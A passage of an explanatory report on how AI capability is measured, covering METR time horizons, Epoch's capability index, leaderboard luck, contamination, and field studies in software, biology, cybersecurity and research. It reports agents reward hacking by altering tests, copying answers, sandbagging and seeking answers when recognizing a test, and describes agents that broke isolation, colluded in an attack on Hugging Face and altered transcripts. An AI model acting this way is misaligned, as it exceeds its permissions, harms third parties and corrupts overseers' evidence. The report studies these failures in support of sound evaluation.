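*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

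### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks without using the time people take to do the tasks. It has to account for missing scores, because nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Old models haven't been tested on the new benchmarks, and new models would score so high on the old ones that nobody bothers to test them.

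The index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It uses the same S-shaped curve as METR:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Examiners use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who took different papers.

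Suppose an older model has an ability of 140, and a is 0.1 for every benchmark. The model scores 27% on a new benchmark. That corresponds to log odds of −1, so the benchmark must have a difficulty of 150. A newer model takes only this benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is also 150. The formula then predicts that the newer model would score 73% on an older benchmark of difficulty 140. In practice, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predictions are as close as possible to the known scores.

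The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with utilities, because the scores don't determine them. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any C − D, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving each a also keeps the predictions the same. Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models.

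METR's curve measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, while the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. An ECI score of 150 therefore doesn't correspond to anything a person can do. But the index can use any benchmark with enough scores, and nobody has to be timed on a 20-hour task.

### What a general factor hides

Giving each model one ability assumes that the same quality lies behind its scores in every subject. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people have such a quality, a general factor of intelligence, to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. AI benchmarks show a similar pattern, with newer and larger models usually beating older and smaller ones at nearly everything.

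But correlations across models released over a long period can exaggerate how general the factor is. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, those with larger vocabularies also run faster, because both improve with age. Among ten-year-olds, the two may be only weakly correlated. Likewise, one number can separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 well and still be a poor guide to the differences between two models released in the same month.

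Suppose two benchmarks, one on coding and one on law, both have a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1. One model scores 60% on both. Another scores 90% on coding and 30% on law. Both models average 60%, so both get an index of 154. A law firm could not tell from the index that the first model answers twice as many legal questions correctly.

The mix of benchmarks also affects which model is ahead, even if neither model changes. If Epoch AI used three such coding benchmarks and one on law, the second model would average 75% and have an index of 161, while the first would stay at 154. As with averages over goals, someone has to decide how much each subject counts. Here the weights depend partly on which benchmarks people happened to build and run. Coding and mathematics are easy to score automatically, so they are likely to be well represented.

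Programming and mathematics are also the subjects in which developers can most easily train a model by trial and error. When Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up, it found them in three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects. It cautioned that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's recent results on judgment are consistent with this caution.

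Someone choosing a model for a particular job will learn more from the separate scores than from the single index, which is better suited to tracking progress over several years, when most abilities have risen together.

### The same models on both scales

Three OpenAI models show how far the two measures agree. The horizons here come from Lee, and the ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

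| Model | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 150 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they give different relative gaps between them. Each doubling of the horizon came with a gain of 5.0 ECI points from GPT-4 to o1, but only 3.5 from o1 to GPT-5. Fithian's result suggests the opposite pattern, since the step from GPT-4 to o1 covers most of the range in which the horizon is easy to raise. Perhaps o1 improved in many subjects that METR doesn't test, while GPT-5 improved most at long software tasks, but three models aren't enough to tell.

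The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon matters because forecasters use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Naam reports a rule of thumb of about five points per doubling, though for the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model an ECI of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. Astra's 50% horizon would be about 32 hours at 5.0 points per doubling and about 83 hours at 3.5. Both estimates are longer than any task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, so METR couldn't have used that suite to find out which is closer.

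The two measures also gave different impressions of Mythos Preview. It reached the limit of what METR's suite could measure, but as Marcus noted, it wasn't far above the existing trend on the ECI. A large gain in software and a moderate gain across all subjects would produce this pattern, but so could the limited precision of the horizon.

Even composite indices can give different results for the same models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, have the same ECI, but Astra scores three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

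METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is based partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

A claim about how fast AI capability is growing needs a scale with equal steps, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has them. Suppose an index rises from 140 to 150 in one year and to 169 in the next, so its annual gain almost doubles, from 10 points to 19. Counting each point above 150 as half a point would keep the models in the same order, but the second year's gain would be 9.5 and the acceleration would disappear.

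One reason to prefer the original units is that each point adds the same amount to a model's log odds on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. But the formula was designed to make this true, so it isn't evidence that each point adds the same amount to what a model can do for a researcher, or to the damage it could cause. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 takes the scale as given, so it doesn't cover this uncertainty.

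## When people or agents optimize the score

The published interval around a time horizon or an index score covers random error in testing one model, but not the effect of choosing which result to publish. If a developer tests a hundred versions and announces the best, part of that score is luck, even if nobody trained on the test and no agent cheated.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose 100 systems take a test. Their true capabilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the test adds independent random error, also from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Because error accounts for half the variance in scores, half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck on average,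 and the winner's expected capability is about 1.8.

| Systems tested | Winner's average score | Winner's expected capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winner is still a good choice, since even a perfect test would find a system with a capability of only about 2.5. But the winner's score of 3.5 is too high. Testing it again would show this, because the second score would average 1.8.

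The result is worse if the hundred scores come from testing one system a hundred times. The best run would then score about 2.5 above the system's true level, entirely by luck. Reporting the best of many variants of a model usually falls in between, because the variants differ from each other, but less than unrelated systems do.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the winning score on real leaderboards. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this thousands of times and scaled down the average excess, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

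On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that score came from luck. The top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Of the 173 entries, 13 are in a leading group whose order is too uncertain to settle. The correction for luck is larger on smaller tests. It is 3.9 points on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks and 0.1 on WildBench's 988 tasks.

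Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It corrects only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for luck in individual runs or anything developers do on purpose.

In the bell-curve example, more selection always raises expected capability, although the score rises twice as fast. Training optimizes a proxy harder than selection does, and can continue past the point where optimizing the proxy helps. OpenAI studied this in the GPT-3 period by training models against a second model that predicted people's preferences. OpenAI measured how far training moved a model's answers from their original distribution, using the same divergence as Garrabrant's measure. On tasks such as summarization,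 models could typically move about 14 bits before the true objective started to get worse. Picking the best of 100 answers moves the distribution by only about 5 bits, and moving it 14 bits would require picking the best of about 60,000.

### What developers do to raise a score

On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and on the strength of its opponents. In early 2025 the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

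They also tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points, so noise could explain the gap between the identical copies. But a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from that noise every time.

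The study's simulation of larger numbers of variants is less reliable. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place but only about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Training on material that resembles the test can also raise scores substantially. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test that draws on Arena requests, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. It gained little on other tasks. Someone who took the higher score as a measure of general ability would be misled, though a developer could reasonably say that the model had learned what Arena users like, which is useful in a chatbot.

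Contamination is a simpler problem, in which a test's questions or answers end up in the training data, intentionally or not. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reviews some of the older evidence. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that one programming contest site had published before September 5, 2021, but solved none of the later ones it tried. In another study, adding one irrelevant clause to mathematics questions lowered models' performance by up to 65%, which could reflect either memorized questions or poor reasoning. These models are several generations old, so the results are better evidence that contamination happens than of how large its effect is today. Outsiders often can't check, because as of October 2024 developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 prominent models.

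### Agents that satisfy the scorer

An agent can also raise its score during the test by satisfying the scorer without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the answer used to check their work. METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating before running them.

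In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs. They say that a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs the intended capability to earn the score. To judge whether a run is misleading, a language model looks for evidence that the test left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the resulting work got credit. The model has to cite the place in the records that supports its judgment. Opening a hidden file without using it doesn't make a run count as misleading, but a broken scorer giving full marks to an empty submission does, even though the agent exploited nothing.

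| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a supported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 67% |
| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 11% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5% |
| Five internal test suites | 981 | 0.3% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 findings. Its questions have answers in published papers, and the agents mostly found the paper and copied the solution. A good researcher would also look for the paper, so the search is a problem only if people read the score as a measure of independent reasoning.

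The audit covered the 494 runs that passed, out of 960 attempts by two models. The models therefore passed 51% of their attempts, but only 17% without a finding against them. The true figure for independent reasoning could be higher, because some of the agents that copied might have solved the problem anyway. The judge also makes mistakes. On 53 runs that people had labeled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions.

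Where they had a suitable comparison, Shao and colleagues also calculated

G = score with the shortcut − score without it,

with scores running from 0 to 1. G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in five cases. The largest was the empty submission that got full marks. In another case, a program that was supposed to infer causes from data scored 0.64 by relying on the order in which the test listed its variables, and 0.02 otherwise. Two of the five come from another team's reports, and the researchers constructed some of their cases as probes, so the five say little about typical inflation. They do establish that a shortcut can account for nearly all of a score.

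#### Why the rates disagree

Cursor, a coding software company, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Shao and colleagues, whose default model was also Claude Opus 4.8, found problems in only 11% of their SWE-bench Pro runs, though they had picked runs that looked suspicious. Cursor's percentage excludes failed runs, and the two audits may also have differed in what the agents could access and what counted as cheating.

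*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling such rates for this reason. It recommends that reports state, among other things, whether the agent could inspect the tests and whether the behavior continues once someone closes the loophole. It cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a variant with further trial-and-error training. Calling this a 23-fold increase would be correct but would hide how low the starting rate was.

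*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks to measure how agents behave when one is available. Across seven leading agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The result applies to tests that contain a shortcut and doesn't show how many ordinary tests do.

In METR's 2025 tests, one model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Every figure in Rogero's table of these results is a multiple of 5%, so METR may have tested each wording as few as 20 times. Some of the differences could easily be due to chance.

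The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, and that the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. The evidence in Rogero's survey is also mixed. Cursor and the designers of ImpossibleBench generally found more cheating in more capable models, though each found one model family that was an exception. The designers of SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models.

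#### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the setup. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

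A score on the assigned tasks would have been a poor guide to these agents' power. An agent given an impossible task should score zero, yet hundreds of these agents took part in a successful attack on a real company. Much of what they achieved depended on cooperation, which a test of isolated agents wouldn't measure.

### Scores that are too low

A model can score below its capability because the tester hasn't found a good way to run it. This failure of elicitation can be large. OpenAI found that changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Testers can compare the setups they try, but they can't measure how far their best setup falls short of the best possible one. If a model didn't cheat, its score is therefore closer to a lower bound on its capability, apart from luck.

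Trying many setups reduces this problem, but luck again inflates the best score. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts, each on a different set of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The best of the ten results will average about 58%. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, though this requires more tasks.

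Deliberate underperformance is harder to measure, because an agent that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Researchers have induced models to underperform in artificial experiments, usually by giving them a reason to avoid a high score. These experiments are evidence that it can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary evaluations. Asking a model whether it failed on purpose is unlikely to settle the question. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones may be a sign of deliberate underperformance, but carelessness can also cause it.

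Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. Recognizing the test raised the score in the successful cases, but it could lower the score of a model that wanted to appear weak. The count also excludes any case where a model recognized the test but carried on as usual.

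An agent can exploit a weakness in a task's scoring without thinking it is being tested. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across such weaknesses while working, and the instructions they receive don't mention evaluation. High rates of reward hacking are therefore weak evidence about how often models change their behavior because they think they are being tested.

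A test can give a false impression even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A test of only casual chats would have missed the problem.

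### What the countermeasures cost and miss

Private tasks make it harder to train on the test. But a developer that hosts its own model can see the requests testers send, as Singh and colleagues point out for the Arena, so the tasks may be less private after the first test. Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. The audit by Shao and colleagues found almost no problems in the five internal suites it covered, but several of the researchers work for Tencent, and outsiders can't confirm that the suites are as sound as they look.

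Fresh tasks avoid the problem of reuse but take more work to write and run. Roig's benchmark reduces the writing by filling 19 question templates with random values, 30 times each. Most models answer each of the 570 questions eight times, giving 4,560 answers per model. Because of that volume, Roig had to leave out some large, slow models. Random values stop a model from memorizing answers, but developers could still train on the templates, which Roig published.

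Keeping tasks secret or writing new ones doesn't remove luck from the scores. Xu and colleagues calculate that it takes about four times as many tasks to halve the expected inflation of the winner's score, or 2,000 for a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified. New tasks can also have the same loopholes as the old ones. The developer Poolside found that agents could get solutions from leftover project history or a web search in all four agent benchmarks it used. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it removed the history and checked its own runs for cheating afterwards.

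#### Reading the transcripts

A reviewer who reads the full record of a run can catch cheating that isn't visible in the score. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability evaluations, which slows the results. Models are quicker reviewers, but they miss cases; the judge in the Frontier Science audit missed 9 of 38. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, models read every run and people checked each finding that counted. The human check removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating in runs that the models wrongly cleared.

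Reviewers also need to look at the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) describes 314 reward-hacking runs in which agents did legitimate work before exploiting the test. Inspecting the test beforehand or checking the final answer wouldn't have caught them. The model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a reviewer who relied on one would miss the other 28%. Rogero notes that if developers penalize a model for reasoning that reviewers flag, it can learn to hide that reasoning and keep cheating.

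The record of an agent's actions may be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though all the changes the investigators saw were small. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and in the cases the investigators saw, their reasoning about transcripts wasn't aimed at human reviewers. But an altered transcript can mislead a human reviewer whatever the agent's motive. Keeping records where the agent can't access them would help.

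#### Several measures

Using several tests reduces the effect of luck. If each of the 100 systems in the earlier example takes four tests with independent errors, the winner's average score is about 2.8 and its expected capability is about 2.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1.8 to 0.6, but this takes four times as many tests.

The improvement is much smaller if the tests share errors. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the winner scores about 3.2 and has an expected capability of 2.0, a gap of 1.2. Poolside's four benchmarks could easily have this problem, since an agent that searches the web for solutions might score higher on several of them. Tests that differ in how an agent could cheat are therefore more useful than extra tests of the same kind.

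#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a particular score, but usually depends on the developer for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Evaluators without such access can't examine unreleased models.

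Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They didn't examine the earlier incidents during training, so they can't say how the agents came to behave as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months. AISI warns that faster release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results.

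## Checking proxies against effects outside the test

A score unaffected by luck or cheating can still be a poor predictor of what an agent will do for a company, a laboratory or an attacker. Checking how well it predicts those outcomes requires measuring them directly and comparing them with the score.

### What makes a proxy reliable

A reliable proxy meets four requirements:

1. It predicts results on new tasks, including results outside any test. Test designers call this predictive validity.
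2. It ranks agents the same way under other reasonable choices, such as a different harness or a different rule for partial credit.
3. It agrees with independent measures of the same ability, which test designers call convergent validity.
4. It still meets the first three requirements once people or agents have a reason to change the score.

A proxy can predict which agent will do better without predicting how well each will do. Suppose three coding agents score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and complete 10%, 15% and 20% of the jobs a company gives them. The test ranks them in the right order, so the company can use it to choose an agent. But a manager who expects the best agent to finish 80% of the jobs will overestimate it by a factor of four.

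Ranking a few agents correctly is also weak evidence that a proxy works, because it can happen by chance. Two unrelated rankings match exactly one time in six for three agents and one time in 24 for four. Field studies are expensive, so they tend to cover only a few models.

On the second requirement, Roig found that newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones at routine office work such as querying databases, although the newer ones generally score higher on standard benchmarks. Roig's employer developed the office test and has an interest in the conclusion. Most of the 35 model configurations were also open models that are now old. Still, the result fits the reversals on OSWorld 2.0, where changing the credit rule changed which agent led.

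Agreement with an outcome that people care about is better evidence than agreement with another test, because two tests can share a loophole.

### Software

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so software has the most outcome data. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR and other experts, because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

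In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The 10 returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If a developer had two jobs like that and eight others that take 5 hours either way, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. But if the developer held back the two big jobs, the trial would show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150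 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

#### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines one reason a benchmark score may overstate an agent's usefulness. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge patches (proposed code changes), but the maintainers of a real project also care whether a patch is readable and whether it breaks something else. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

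The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points below their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The models had passed the automated tests on about 56% of the problems, so the adjusted approval rate was roughly 32%. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the problem.

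The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates across all five models, but only 4.1 points faster (standard error 12.1) without GPT-5.

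Automated tests can also be too strict. In METR's check, the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate, but only among problems that models often failed, and a faulty test matters only when an agent writes a correct fix that the test rejects.

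#### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

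| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Measuring the effect of AI in lines of code would therefore give a rise of 1,630%, while counting releases would give a rise of 30%.

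Excluding agents that work alone, AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 140%, more than four times the 30% rise in releases. The usual summary instead gives a rise in commits of up to 180%, which includes those agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves.

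Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the two substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the stage's output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

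If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21%. No increase in X can raise Y by more than 26%, because the reviewers become the bottleneck.

The effect shrinks again once the software reaches users. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

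The study isn't a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they are about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on 12 weeks of earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. The pattern across the stages is also harder to explain this way than any one figure, because developers who were simply busier would probably have produced more releases too. The researchers also couldn't observe most of the software that companies build for their own use.

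These results are compatible with METR's trials, which measured time per task. A developer who runs several agents at once can produce far more code even if no task gets finished sooner. A benchmark of coding tasks can help a company choose a coding agent, but a company that wants to estimate how much more software it will ship also has to know how much time its people spend on review and other later steps.

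### Biology

In biology, the concern is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Models answer written questions about such work very well, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in an actual laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests.

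The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other results slightly favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it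 deserves less confidence than the main result.

Effects were much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4, which is the figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.4. The lower end of the confidence interval for the 3.4 is about 2.4, which is inside the laboratory trial's interval. Because the intervals overlap and the two studies used different tasks, the gap is likely but not certain.

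Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions are written by experts who already know which technical terms to use. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Written questions don't test for these problems, and they don't account for laboratory skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

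Biology experts and experienced forecasters overestimated the effect of AI even though they knew about the gap between tests and laboratories. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. The actual rates were lower than they predicted both with and without AI.

For a release decision, the trial is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that novices can do the work with AI help. It isn't evidence that they can't, because the models date from mid-2025 and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

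### Cybersecurity

Attackers don't take part in controlled trials, so the evidence on cybersecurity comes mainly from simulations and incidents. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the agents try to break into. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real, unauthorized incident.

The incident shows, as a range can't, that agents can break into at least some real systems, so success in a simulation isn't merely a product of the simulation. But one incident doesn't give a success rate. If one in ten groups of agents with an opportunity like this succeeded, the risk per opportunity would be much higher than if one in ten thousand did, but the public would read the same headline in both cases. Unsuccessful attempts are also less likely to come to light. On a range, the tester knows how many attempts each agent made but has to guess how closely the simulated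 network resembles a real one.

A range can overstate or understate how powerful an agent is, and neither error would be visible in the score. If the range has no defenders who respond to alarms, it will overstate what an agent could do against a well-run company. But if the tester runs each agent alone with a small budget, the range will understate the danger from a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

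Evaluators could check the ranges by ranking several agents on them, then running the same agents against real networks with the owners' permission. Until they do, a good result on a range is a reason to restrict an agent, but a poor result is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers from Princeton University and elsewhere, describes a test that is closer to real research than most. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

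The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online, which many had done on Frontier Science. The graders also knew the subject better than an overworked conference reviewer would.

Two papers are a very small sample, though. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each would fail on both a quarter of the time. The original authors might also undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the results are more credible because they match METR's recent finding that models are better at coding than at judgment.

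A high score on well-specified coding tasks would have correctly predicted that the agents could do the engineering, but a reader who took it as a measure of research ability would have expected too much. Mathematics is different when the problem is already stated, because a computer-checked proof of an Erdős conjecture is as valid outside the test as in it. The score then predicts the outcome as well as any measure could, but only for proving statements that someone else has chosen.

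### How reviewers grade the studies

Two reviews from 2026 examine how far people can trust evaluations of AI agents. One looks at benchmarks in general and the other at evidence that AI could escape human control.

#### Benchmarks

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides a test of an agent into three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the users or the environment, and judging the results. He gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

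V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban calls this formula a heuristic and doesn't claim to have proved it. The three factors are different kinds of quantity, so their product has no clear numerical meaning, and he couldn't estimate the third for any of the five benchmark setups he examined. The formula is more useful as a reminder that careful grading can't fix a bad set of tasks than as a calculation.

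Caban's examples are more persuasive. A study of ten agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. On a customer-service test, replacing the model that played the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. He also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, which found that none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

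His own survey concerns the third stage. When two graders judge the same runs, some of their agreement is due to chance. A standard correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

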